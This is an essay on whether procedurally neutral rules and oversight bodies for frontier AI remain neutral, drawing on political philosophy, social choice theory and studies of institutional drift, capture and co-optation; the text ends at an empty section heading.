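# Procedural neutrality in AI governance: whether neutral rules and oversight bodies stay neutral

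## What procedural neutrality means

A decision-making rule is procedurally neutral when people can state and justify it without first ranking the values they disagree about. Courts, election commissions and central banks all claim some version of this neutrality. So do many of the bodies that governments and companies have set up to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

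Suppose one group wants the state to license dangerous AI models before release, while another wants it to leave developers alone until a model has hurt someone. Neither is likely to persuade the other soon, but they may be able to agree on a six-member panel, with each side naming three members. The members hear evidence in public and publish their reasons, and the panel needs four votes to act. Both groups can accept this arrangement without changing their positions on licensing.

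Each group's view on licensing is a substantive value commitment, a position on what is good or right. The hearings, published reasons and four-vote threshold are procedures, which set how to decide without determining the answer. The bargain depends on keeping procedure separate from substantive values, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can do that completely.

The groups don't need neutral motives for accepting the panel. One may expect to win most of the votes, and the other may fear something worse from the legislature. *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), by the political theorist Alan Patten, treats neutrality for non-neutral reasons as familiar, giving the example that the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway simply to keep Sweden's friendship. A procedure is neutral if it can be justified without ranking the values in dispute, whatever each side hopes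 to get from it.

### Why AI disputes end up with a procedure

People disagree about how much risk AI policy should accept, how far it should protect speech, what fairness requires and how much national advantage is worth. They have no shared ranking of these concerns. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, attributes part of the difficulty to the number of people with a stake, because developers, users, regulators and affected groups often want incompatible things from the same system. An engineer can tune a system to any one group's wishes, but LaCroix considers the choice among them a matter of governance.

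Fairness shows how hard the disagreement can be to settle. De Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, uses the case of COMPAS, an algorithm that courts have used in sentencing to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. To illustrate the conflict with invented figures, suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. The score flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 16 do. In both groups, a flag is right 80% of the time and the score catches 80% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20%), against 4 of 80 in the second (5%). If the rates of wrongful flags were made equal, at least one of the other two figures would have to differ between the groups. More data will not settle which figure matters most, and de Fine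 Licht argues that any resolution puts one ethical principle above another.

He proposes first using analysis to narrow the options, rejecting any system that does worse than a rival on at least one count and better on none. Where fundamental values still conflict, he leaves the choice to a fair procedure with publicity, inclusion, relevant reasons and a right of appeal.

Some disagreements can be left unresolved, as when a chatbot sets out several views on abortion without choosing one. But *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that a shared safety policy, or a public standard for evaluating models, cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely. Somebody has to set one rule that also binds the people who argued against it, and those people will want a reason to put up with it.

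*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge AI answers on political questions, gives a practical reason for neutrality, which is to keep legitimacy and trust on both sides. Trust is then part of the test for neutrality, but it is hard to measure. The paper cites the "hostile media effect", a much-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. A complaint from a committed party is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own.

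For frontier AI, the institutional version of procedural neutrality is stakeholder-neutral oversight, which is designed so that no company, party, government or interest group controls its findings. Outside evaluators, which are organisations independent of an AI company, do some of this work by testing the company's models or inspecting its safety practices.

### Three tests and a playing field

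Arguments about biased institutions often confuse the reasons for a rule, the purpose of the people running it and its results. Patten separates these with a schema in which a state, with certain intentions, adopts a policy that has certain expected effects. An institution has neutrality of aim when it does not set out to favour any one party or conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living). It has neutrality of effect when its decisions leave no party or conception of the good better or worse placed than another. Procedural neutrality concerns intentions rather than effects. It is close to what Patten calls neutrality of justification, which a state violates when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the worth of some conception of the good.

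In one of his examples, a local authority lifts a ban on team sports on a field it owns and lets any group sign up to play whatever it likes. Many residents want softball and a handful want cricket. The rule passes the test of procedure because it ranks neither sport, and the test of aim because nobody at the authority is trying to promote softball. It fails the test of effect because the softball players get their games, while the cricketers get a field but have too few people for a proper match.

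That failure should not count for much on its own. Patten observes that almost every policy fails the test of effect, including ones that hardly any liberal would give up. Legal protection of basic liberties, for instance, makes it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to flourish than if the law locked people into them. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports that most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality describe their own position as neutrality of justification. He also notes the philosopher Michael Pendlebury's objection that justification and effect are not so cleanly separate, because the fact that a policy disadvantages a particular group can sometimes affect how strong its justification is.

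The test of aim errs the other way, by permitting too much. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether a religion is true but establish it as the official church because a link with the majority faith will strengthen the state's authority. Their aim is civic, so the law passes the test, but most people would call an official church a plain departure from neutrality. Patten proposes a further test, neutrality of treatment, which compares how much a policy helps or hinders each side. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and the goods of its rival at 25% is unequal treatment, even if the difference changes nobody's behaviour. This test is useful for oversight bodies too, because an observer can often see what a rule demands of each party well before its effects are known.

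### Baselines and defaults

To judge a rule's effect, we need a baseline, the state of affairs against which we measure balance, bias or distortion. In the playing field case, the obvious baseline is the old ban. Compared with the ban, softball gained a lot, cricket gained almost nothing, and neither lost. But if the baseline is an arrangement in which the authority had got both sports going, the open sign-up sheet looks like a loss for cricket.

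The AI panel has a more acute version of the same problem. Suppose its rule is to restrict any model that adds risk. The rule does not specify a baseline, and the two groups would not agree on one. If the members measure from a world without AI, nearly every capable model adds some risk. If they measure from what people can already do with the models on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk can get through where a single large one would have failed.

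A default is what happens when a body cannot reach a decision. The panel has six members, three named by each side, and needs four votes to act. If the law allows a model's release unless the panel objects, three members are enough to secure the release. If the law forbids release until the panel approves, three are enough to block it. Both versions give each member one vote and set the same threshold, but a party-line vote always produces the default, so whoever drafted that clause has in effect decided the outcome in ordinary cases.

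### Drift, conversion, layering and capture

A rule can begin neutral in one or more of these senses and end up somewhere else without anyone repealing it. In ordinary speech people say that such a body has "drifted". Political scientists use the word for only one of several processes, and the vocabulary comes largely from Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's introduction to *Beyond Continuity* (2005), which complained that scholars tended to understate gradual change or to file it under minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), took over the scheme and tightened it. (It also includes displacement, the replacement of old rules by new ones.)

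Drift, in the narrow sense, happens when a rule stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of Japan, where people moved to the cities and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party stayed dominant partly by neglecting to reallocate parliamentary seats to match.

Conversion happens when the people who apply a rule use it for a new purpose without changing the rule itself. They exploit an ambiguity in the wording, or new people take charge and read the rule differently. The YMCA, for example, moved over a long period from a mainly religious mission to a broad community one.

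Layering adds new rules to an institution's old ones and gradually changes what the institution does. It suits people who can add rules to an institution but lack the power to abolish it. For example, a school system that adds vouchers formally keeps its neighbourhood schools, but the vouchers may undermine them over time.

Capture differs from the other terms because it concerns who caused a change and for whose benefit. It occurs when a regulated interest acts to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, uses the word only for a consistent or repeated shift brought about "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* The standard example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate attorney, advised a railroad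 president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter is only a prediction by an interested observer. It does not prove that the commission went on to side with the railroads.

Capture can work through any of the other three. A company might lobby to keep an outdated threshold (drift), get sympathetic officials appointed who will read the rule its way (conversion) or win a special exemption (layering). All three can also happen with no company involved. Identifying capture also requires someone to say what the public interest was. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that this is hard and suggests using the aims a legislature has written into statute as one possible standard, which helps where the statute is clear.

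Telling the processes apart takes judgement. *From metaphors to measures* (Rocco and Thurston, 2013) found that the literature had not produced clear empirical indicators for them. Intent does not distinguish drift from conversion, because drift can also be deliberate. The Japanese politicians knew quite well what they gained by not acting. A better sign of conversion is that someone has begun to apply the rule in a new way, while a better sign of drift is that officials apply it exactly as before and get different results.

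### Five questions for any neutral body

Bodies as unlike as a broadcasting regulator and an AI testing institute become comparable if one puts the same questions to each:

1. Between whom was the rule neutral?
2. What did it leave open?
3. Who filled the gap?
4. Who gained?
5. What could correct it?

A rule is neutral between particular parties, usually the ones who negotiated it. The AI panel is even-handed between licensers and their opponents, but people abroad who will use the models, or lose work to them, have no seat on it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) makes a related point about AI systems, which can represent a wide range of opinions and still process them all through fixed categories and scoring rules that seem neutral and that the people affected can hardly contest. It argues that pluralism should extend to authority over how a problem is framed and what counts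 as evidence.

Every rule leaves something open to interpretation, and Mahoney and Thelen think this will always be so because no wording can cover every situation. Their example is unemployment benefit for people "actively seeking work", a phrase officials have to interpret every day. The panel has to interpret "dangerous" in the same way.

The people who fill the gaps in a rule can matter more than what its drafters wanted. Mahoney and Thelen describe the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress deliberately made weak when it created the agency in 1964. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

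A group that gains from a rule did not necessarily steer it. Large firms, for example, may well have gained from American workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that these firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia, because the political system makes any change difficult, or because the public likes it.

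Correction has to address whatever changed. Suppose the panel licenses models built with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less. A right to appeal individual decisions would not fix this, because the panel would have applied its threshold correctly every time.

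## Can any procedure be neutral between values?

The imaginary AI panel lets licensers and their opponents settle a dispute while they go on disagreeing about values. A sceptic would reply that the panel only hides the disagreement, and that every other procedure does the same:

1. A procedure must fix who takes part, what is on the agenda, who bears the burden of proof, how votes count and what the default is.
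2. Each of these choices changes outcomes.
3. Each choice therefore needs a justification.
4. The justification will appeal to values that people contest.

If all four premises hold, no procedure is neutral between values.

In 1980 the American constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe made a well-known argument of this kind against John Hart Ely's theory that judges should keep the political process fair and leave the choice of values to elected bodies. Tribe replied that judges cannot recognise an unfair process without some view of what people are entitled to. A law that burdens one group may come from prejudice or from a sound judgement about what the group does, and judges cannot tell which from the voting record.

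### Participants and agendas

It is hard to deny that a procedure must fix the things on the sceptic's list. If the drafters leave one out, whoever runs the procedure has to supply it. Even a coin toss needs somebody to name the two options. Requiring unanimity doesn't avoid the problem, because a body that required it would apply its default most of the time. The philosopher John Rawls (2005) observes in *Political Liberalism* that citizens can rarely if ever expect unanimity, so a reasonable democratic constitution has to include majority voting or something like it.

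Organisers often settle the agenda before anyone votes. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* describes a project in which 30 community organisations helped train an image generator to draw inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. The project then gathered 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority voting to turn them into training targets. The trained model won more comparisons than the original, but voting could not restore concerns dropped during the workshops. The training method also required a winner and a loser in each pair, although raters often called a pair neutral, which could mean that they saw a trade-off or had too little information to judge.

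The order of votes can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose an assembly has three blocs of equal size and three options for frontier AI: licensing (L), audits (A) and voluntary rules (V). One bloc ranks them L-A-V, another A-V-L and the last V-L-A. Two of the three blocs prefer L to A, two prefer A to V, and two prefer V to L, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the option left over:

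| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against A | L | L against V | V |
| A against V | A | A against L | L |
| V against L | V | V against A | A |

The last option to enter the vote always wins. A chair who knows the voters' rankings can therefore decide the policy by setting the order of the options, without breaking any rule.

If voters look ahead, the chair can still pick the winner, but needs a different order to do it. In the first row of the table, V wins, which is the worst result for the L-A-V bloc. If that bloc votes for A in the opening round, A goes through and then beats V. When all three blocs look ahead in this way, A wins in the first row, V in the second and L in the third.

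Counting the votes differently does not help either. If each bloc gives two points to its favourite and one to its second choice, all three options tie. Because each option here stands in the same relation to the other two, any rule that treats the blocs alike and the options alike must produce a tie, which something outside the votes has to break.

But this is a special case. If the last bloc swaps its lower two choices, so that it ranks V-A-L, majorities prefer A to both L and V, and A wins under all three orders. The sceptic should therefore claim only that each procedural choice can change outcomes. The order of votes does so when preferences are circular or when voters can't foresee later votes. When preferences are circular, the assembly could draw the order by lot. The order would still decide the result, but each option would have one chance in three, and nobody could say beforehand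 whom the procedure favoured.

### May's theorem and the burden of proof

With only two options there is no order to manipulate, and mathematics gives a surprisingly strong result. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May considered rules by which any number of people, each voting for one of two options or abstaining, reach a decision or a tie. He asked what would follow if a rule always gave a result and met three conditions:

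- **Anonymity:** the result depends on how many people vote each way and not on who they are.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option wins.

May proved that simple majority rule meets these conditions and that no other rule does. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose 40 people vote for licensing, 40 vote against and 20 abstain. If everyone who voted switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one abstainer then votes for licensing, positive responsiveness requires licensing to win, 41 to 40, and to keep winning with each further vote in its favor.

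A supermajority rule fails the neutrality condition. Suppose licensing needs 60 votes out of 100. It fails with 55 in favour and 45 against, and it fails again if everyone switches sides. Under a neutral rule, reversing every vote would reverse the result, so this rule favours the status quo. Drafters could restore the symmetry by requiring 60 votes for either option and treating anything in between as a tie. But that version breaks positive responsiveness, since one extra vote at 50–50 leaves the tie in place, and someone still has to decide what happens in a tie.

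"Neutrality" here is a technical term meaning that a rule treats all options alike, whatever their labels. A majority vote to establish a state church satisfies it. Two sides might also agree on a supermajority rule, which violates neutrality by favoring the status quo, without ranking the values in dispute, because each fears losing a narrow vote. That justification is less persuasive in AI policy because a supermajority rule protects inaction, which supporters of licensing may consider the greater danger.

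The burden of proof contains a similar asymmetry. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the harm of releasing a dangerous model and *R* the harm of restricting a safe one. To minimize expected harm, a panel should restrict the model when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *D*). If a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong restriction, the panel should restrict at any probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a wrong restriction is three times as bad, it is 75%. Whoever sets the standard of proof therefore effectively sets a ratio between the two harms, and that ratio is a large part of what licensers and their opponents disagree about.

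### What a justification can appeal to

Some procedural choices, such as which day a committee meets, need very little justification. People can also accept a rule because they need some rule and this one is already in place. But when a choice foreseeably helps one side, the other side will ask for a reason. Even the use of a lottery has a reason behind it, that no option has a better claim than the rest. The sceptic therefore needs to weaken this premise only slightly, to say that the choices that matter need justifying.

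It is harder to say whether the justification always appeals to contested values. Nearly every value is contested if that means somebody, somewhere, rejects it. But if it means that the parties to this dispute disagree about the value, the premise is often false, since licensers and their opponents may both think that a panel should hear evidence from each side before it decides.

In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore argued that people who reach a disagreement they cannot resolve should fall back on beliefs they still share and argue from there. He acknowledged that this neutrality of justification rests on a moral idea, respect for persons. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* counts him among those who think a state can give neutral justifications for some perfectionist policies. Perfectionists base their ethics or politics on an objective account of the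 good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007).

Rawls concedes to the sceptic that his theory is neutral in neither procedure nor effect, and claims only neutrality of aim. He counts a procedure as neutral only if people can justify it without any moral values, or with only thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. His own theory fails this test because its principles deal with liberties, opportunities and shares of income. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that he considered neutrality of effect impossible and thought attempts to counteract such effects futile. He bases his claim to neutrality of aim on political values that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept.

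Some religious fundamentalists and defenders of autocracy reject democratic constitutions outright. Rawls calls their doctrines politically unreasonable and does not claim to have found terms they would accept. This limits the neutrality he offers, as a sceptic can fairly point out. But he was addressing people who do accept constitutional democracy, and the limit does not show that his terms favour some of them over others.

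### Whether fair hearings are enough

Stuart Hampshire criticised Rawls for putting too much substance into a theory of justice. "Outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be," he wrote in a 1993 review. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he treats moral conflict as permanent, both between people and within them, and looks for common ground in the old legal maxim that one must hear the other side. Courts, councils and parliaments do this in different ways, but he thought they all shared the principle.

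Joshua Cohen, in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, quotes that sentence to disagree with it. He argues that procedural and substantive values are inseparable. Suppose an assembly hears a religious minority at length and then votes to ban its worship. The minority asks why it should obey. "You had an equal vote" is an answer only if equal votes matter, and they presumably matter because each citizen's convictions deserve respect. But that is also a reason not to ban the worship. Someone who accepts the vote for this reason has accepted part of a case for religious liberty, a substantive right.

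Cohen rejects the sceptic's conclusion, though he accepts that even the fairest procedures contain substantive values. He argues that if people with different moral outlooks can agree on democratic procedures, they can agree on some substantive principles too. He points out that a nihilist could accept the same link between procedure and substance and conclude that agreement on either is hopeless. Who is right depends on whether people can in fact agree on anything, and the sceptical argument contains no evidence about this.

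Jeremy Waldron would object to how much Cohen expects people to agree on. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron argues that people disagree about justice and rights as well as the good life, but still need shared laws. He defends majority voting as a way of respecting them all, because it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. A test that accepted only procedures with just results would reopen the disagreement that made the procedure necessary. Waldron and Cohen disagree about whether the equality that justifies the vote also limits what the majority may decide. Both accept that voting rests on some idea of equality, which is enough for the sceptic to refute a claim that it is completely value-free.

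Hardly anyone should want to claim that a procedure stands outside all values. Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, meaning that people adopt it in some area because of other, non-neutral values. In his own theory, the upstream value is a fair opportunity for each person to pursue the life they have chosen. He uses this to answer the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had objected that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point already contained an individualist view of the good life. That objection damages a theory that is supposed to stand outside all values, but not one that is openly based on a particular value and meant to be neutral only downstream of it. Brian Feltham similarly argues, in a doctoral thesis at University College London, that people must appeal to other values to decide when and how to be neutral.

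Downstream neutrality has built-in limits. Patten says the state does not owe neutral treatment to ways of life that would deny other people the same opportunity, and that strong enough reasons can override neutrality even where it applies.

### Neutrality by degrees

The sceptic also assumes that a procedure is either neutral or not, which Joseph Raz denied. His former student Steven Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz thought the liberal state should not be neutral about how people live. Raz nevertheless argued, in a phrase that Dai and Xiao quote, that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". If he is right, one procedure may still be much better than another even though none is perfectly neutral. Dai and Xiao point to researchers who have used the idea to test how language models answer political questions.

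Degrees of neutrality are useful only if there is something to measure, and neutrality of treatment is one candidate. Patten compares two ways a philanthropist might divide money between two projects. She can give them equal sums, or give whatever amounts would make them equally successful. Giving equal sums is equal treatment, and it is easy to measure.

Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a counterpart in a hearing before the AI panel. The panel could leave both sides to pay for their own experts, lend both the same technical staff, or give each side whatever help it lacked, such as computing time for a civil society group and legal advice for a small developer. A large company with its own laboratory would do best if each side paid for its own experts. Patten regards the first approach, in which the state does not intervene, as the purest form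 of neutral treatment, but he thinks a state sometimes has good reason to prefer one of the others. So the measure narrows the argument but doesn't end it, because people still have to choose which kind of equality they want.

The premise about contested values therefore holds better for some parts of a procedure than for others. Both sides in the licensing dispute can use values they share to justify public hearings, written reasons and equal speaking time. They will find it much harder to justify the burden of proof and the default this way, because any reason for setting them one way rather than another is likely to be a view about how much risk to accept. A lottery or a compromise threshold may be the best they can do, and each side may accept it without thinking it correct.

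### How writers on AI use the argument

De Fine Licht applies his procedure for value conflicts to a system at the Swedish Public Employment Service that predicts which jobseekers are close enough to finding work to join a support programme. A neural network got 68% of its predictions right and a simpler, more understandable model got 66%, a difference of about 2,000 correct predictions in every 100,000 decisions. But Swedish authorities must justify decisions about individuals by reference to the rules, and officials find that harder when they cannot follow how the system reached its prediction. The agency is supposed to uphold both accuracy and legality.

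When such a conflict is fundamental, he relies on what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where no independent standard identifies the right result and a fair procedure makes the result just. The people concerned deliberate, then vote or combine their preferences in some other way. For the procedure to be fair, he also requires a cooperative spirit and a body that enforces the other conditions.

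A sceptic about the procedure's neutrality would first question its conditions. Relevant reasons are those that all parties have grounds to accept, and they typically serve the common good. Participants cannot win merely by saying that something is true or that it benefits them, although de Fine Licht lets their experience change the weight of reasons already under discussion. Inclusion requires a balance between those who use the service, those who pay for it and those who work there, but no formula determines that balance. The earlier choice of which conflicts count as fundamental may matter more, because the officials who make it also decide when the public gets a say.

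He replies that he chose the least controversial conditions he could find, those on which theories of procedural justice and actual institutions overlap most. He also ties them to the commitments of a democratic state, which in Sweden include a published list of core values for public officials. This is a good answer for a Swedish agency because, although the procedure rests on substantive values, its users mostly share them and its officials are bound to respect them. The answer is weaker for frontier AI, where the developer, the customers and the people at risk may live under different constitutions or under governments that recognise no such list.

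Monika Zalnieriute, in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, thinks the reliance on procedure is itself the problem. She uses "procedural fetishism" to mean excessive faith in transparency, due process and similar safeguards as ways to control power. Procedures look politically neutral, which suits companies and regulators because they can be seen to act without prohibiting anything. Her example is courts that add safeguards to mass surveillance but avoid ruling on whether it is necessary or proportionate. She argues that debates about AI audits likewise crowd out questions about who owns the technology, who mines the minerals and who does the badly paid labelling work.

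Her second charge is that procedure makes power legitimate. She cites psychological research finding that people judge the justice of a decision more by how it was made than by its outcome. A company can exploit this, and she says Facebook created its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, mainly to appear to be doing the right thing. The research shows that such a strategy could work, but not why a particular company set up a board, since a sincere founder would have the same reason to want a fair process.

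Zalnieriute grants that safeguards are valuable in making automated decisions accurate, consistent and fair, but she objects to relying on procedures alone. The remedies she prefers, such as a data privacy treaty that binds AI companies directly, higher taxes and the break-up of large firms, would all need procedures of their own. Somebody would have to decide whether a company had broken the treaty, and the company would want a hearing. Her criticism is therefore most useful as a test of what conclusions a procedure allows. Auditors who check only whether a developer's paperwork is in order cannot conclude that the developer should not have built the system, whereas a licensing panel can.

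Caputo (2026) proposes quite different remedies, but his account of American administrative law gives her worry some support. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that as government became more technical, courts increasingly checked agencies' procedures instead of the substance of their decisions. They ask for a record and for reasons, and when they do look at the substance, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than whether it is correct. He thinks these devices preserved legality but had drawbacks. One recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change a single number. The old number stays in force during such a process, so a long procedure that is open to everyone favours the status quo, much as a supermajority rule does.

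### Why a biased start need not get worse

The sceptical argument does establish that any procedure, at a given moment, rests on some values and leaves some people better placed than another procedure would have. Founders are therefore wrong to promise a body with no values in it, even when it first opens. In disputes about risk, a procedure's default and burden of proof will probably depend on the values in dispute.

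None of the four premises involves time, however. A panel that permits release whenever its members are deadlocked favours release from the start, and if nothing changes, it will favour release to the same degree in twenty years. The legislature might also correct this by switching the default between permitting and blocking release each year, or by adding a seventh member. The argument that the panel was never perfectly neutral holds in either case, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

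To predict a growing bias, the sceptic would have to add a mechanism. In the assembly with three blocs, one such mechanism might be a rule that the winning bloc names the next chair. If the chair holds the vote between L and A first, V wins, and the next chair will enter V last again. The bloc that prefers voluntary rules can then go on winning for as long as the rankings stay the same and nobody votes strategically. If the assembly instead draws the order by lot each year, V may still win the first year, but its chance of winning the next is one in three. The two assemblies differ only in whether a win brings control over the next agenda, which is the sort of fact that theories of institutional change study. A critic who finds a bias in an old institution therefore needs to know how large it was when the institution began.

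## Why neutral rules change in use

Research on American government gives four reasons why a procedure may come to favour one side, or keep favouring it. Politicians write procedures to suit their own side, agencies and later politicians move policy away from the original bargain, organisations absorb the outside groups they depend on, and some groups use open procedures far more than others.

### Procedures that favour the side that wrote them

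A legislature that hands a job to an agency soon knows less about the job than the agency does. Close monitoring would help but is expensive. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed that politicians use procedure to deal with this problem. They argued that much of administrative law exists for "helping elected politicians retain control of policymaking", as quoted in Wikisum's *Administrative procedures as instruments of political control*, part of an archive of graduate students' notes.

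On their account, when an agency must collect and publish information, politicians learn what it is planning while they can still threaten it. Rights to complain or sue shift the work of monitoring the agency to the affected groups and the courts. Because opposition from anyone with these rights burdens an agency, it will tend to avoid policies those groups dislike. Politicians can therefore steer an agency for years by deciding who gets which rights.

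A majority that wants strict licensing might set up the AI panel and let any qualified safety researcher demand a hearing on a model. The rule names no party and ranks no values. But the panel can avoid hearings most easily by keeping safety researchers happy, and that will still be true after the majority has lost office. A majority that preferred to leave developers alone could get the opposite result by requiring a cost study before every restriction. Political scientists call this stacking the deck. Postell (2023), summarising the literature, reports the claim that Congress uses structure and procedure this way to favour its preferred constituencies, both immediately and in the long run. The theory is better at explaining why a bias persists than why it would grow.

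The history of the Administrative Procedure Act, which still governs how US agencies make rules, fits the theory fairly well. President Roosevelt vetoed a similar but stricter bill in 1940, when the Democrats could expect to keep running the agencies. A Democratic Congress passed the Act in 1946, months before the party lost both chambers, and the new procedural rights made existing policies harder to change. The timing is only suggestive, because Roosevelt also cited the pending report of an expert committee on administrative procedure in his veto message, and a world war fell between the two bills.

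A more direct test went against the theory. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays to doctors. If Congress had designed the agency's procedures to favour the doctors it meant to benefit, the agency should have responded most to them. Instead, it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. According to the article, Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

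Winners also rarely write the procedures alone. Terry Moe, as quoted in Wikisum's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, described how labour imposed awkward devices on the US workplace safety agency to force it to act, while business used the political compromise to give it a fragmented structure. An agency designed this way may serve neither side well.

### Agencies and later politicians

McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, later described procedure as a bargain that legislators and the president make in advance, because each would otherwise be tempted to push the agency away from the deal afterwards. In a commentary on the article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle added that the coalition behind the deal also has to worry about the coalitions that will succeed it.

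Political scientists call these two dangers bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift. They use "drift" more loosely than Mahoney and Thelen, who count an agency's new reading of its statute as conversion.

A simple spatial model shows how both can happen. In the model, AI policy lies on a line from 0 (no oversight) to 10 (strict oversight). One chamber of the legislature prefers 3, the other prefers 5, and the president prefers 7. An agency sets the policy, and only a new law that all three accept can overturn its choice.

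Suppose the three originally agreed on 5 and the agency moves to 7. Both chambers want to lower it, but the president refuses because 7 is the president's ideal policy. If the agency moves to 3 instead, the first chamber refuses to raise it. Anywhere from 3 to 7, stricter oversight would make the first chamber worse off and weaker oversight would make the president worse off, so no new law can pass. The agency can therefore choose any point in that range without being overruled. If it chose 2, all three would prefer 3 and could pass a law to overrule it.

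Now an election shifts the three ideal points to 6, 7 and 9. A policy of 5 is too lax for all three, so they overturn it, although no rule of procedure has changed. They could agree on 6, or on anything up to just short of 7, where the first chamber would be no better off than at 5. An agency that expected this might move to 6 on its own, making its decisions stricter without a new statute.

Horn and Shepsle's point creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a bargain to last. Suppose the founders also require the consent of a council whose members serve long terms and whose ideal point is 2:

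| Who must agree to a new law | Ideal points | Policies the agency can choose safely | Does 5 survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 7 | Yes |
| The three after the election | 6, 7, 9 | 6 to 9 | No |
| The original three and the council | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 2 to 7 | Yes |
| The three after the election and the council | 2, 6, 7, 9 | 2 to 9 | Yes |

The council saves the compromise from the election, but it also gives the agency more room to depart from the compromise in the meantime.

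These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- Policy varies along one line, and each actor prefers whatever is nearer to their ideal point.
- Each chamber behaves like a single person.
- Everyone knows everyone else's ideal point, and passing a law costs nothing.
- The legislature cannot override the president's veto.
- No court can reverse the agency, and politicians cannot punish it by other means, such as cutting its budget.

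In the United States, Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the two chambers in the model could always do so, the president's veto would have no effect and the agency's original range would shrink to between 3 and 5. If passing a law took a lot of effort, the range would widen, because politicians would tolerate small departures.

There is some evidence that politicians think ahead as Horn and Shepsle describe. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) tests the idea on US trade legislation from 1890 to 1990 and reports strong evidence that legislators consider who is likely to hold power next when they decide how much discretion to give an agency. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* describes related work on groups that insulate their policies so that the policies survive when the groups lose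 power. These findings show that politicians fear their successors, but they are weaker evidence of how often successors actually change a policy.

### Organisations that absorb outsiders

In the spatial model, an agency's preferences are fixed. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how an agency acquires its preferences. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop one of the country's poorest regions.

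The TVA was a new federal agency that needed local support. It adopted a "grass-roots" doctrine of working through the valley's existing institutions, and it left much of its farm programme to the agricultural colleges and their advisory services. This arrangement did not formally favour any group, but the colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly spoke for better-off farmers. Selznick found that the TVA came to side with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. It also retreated from a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

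Selznick called this process co-optation. An organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its stability or existence, and the outsiders then change what it does. Nobody had to bribe the TVA, because its local allies helped to protect its electricity programme from powerful enemies.

He also described how methods become ends. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957) he wrote that to institutionalise is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". TVA staff had adopted the grass-roots doctrine partly to survive, but they came to defend it as a principle, which made it harder for them to ask whom it served. An official who has spent a career perfecting a hearing procedure may likewise resist changing it even when it has plainly stopped working.

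Selznick studied one agency closely but did not compare it with a similar agency that had kept its distance from local groups. His book therefore shows that co-optation can happen, and in some detail how, but not how common it is. The conditions he described are easy to recognise elsewhere, for instance where an outside evaluator needs an AI company's permission to see its models.

### Unequal use of open procedures

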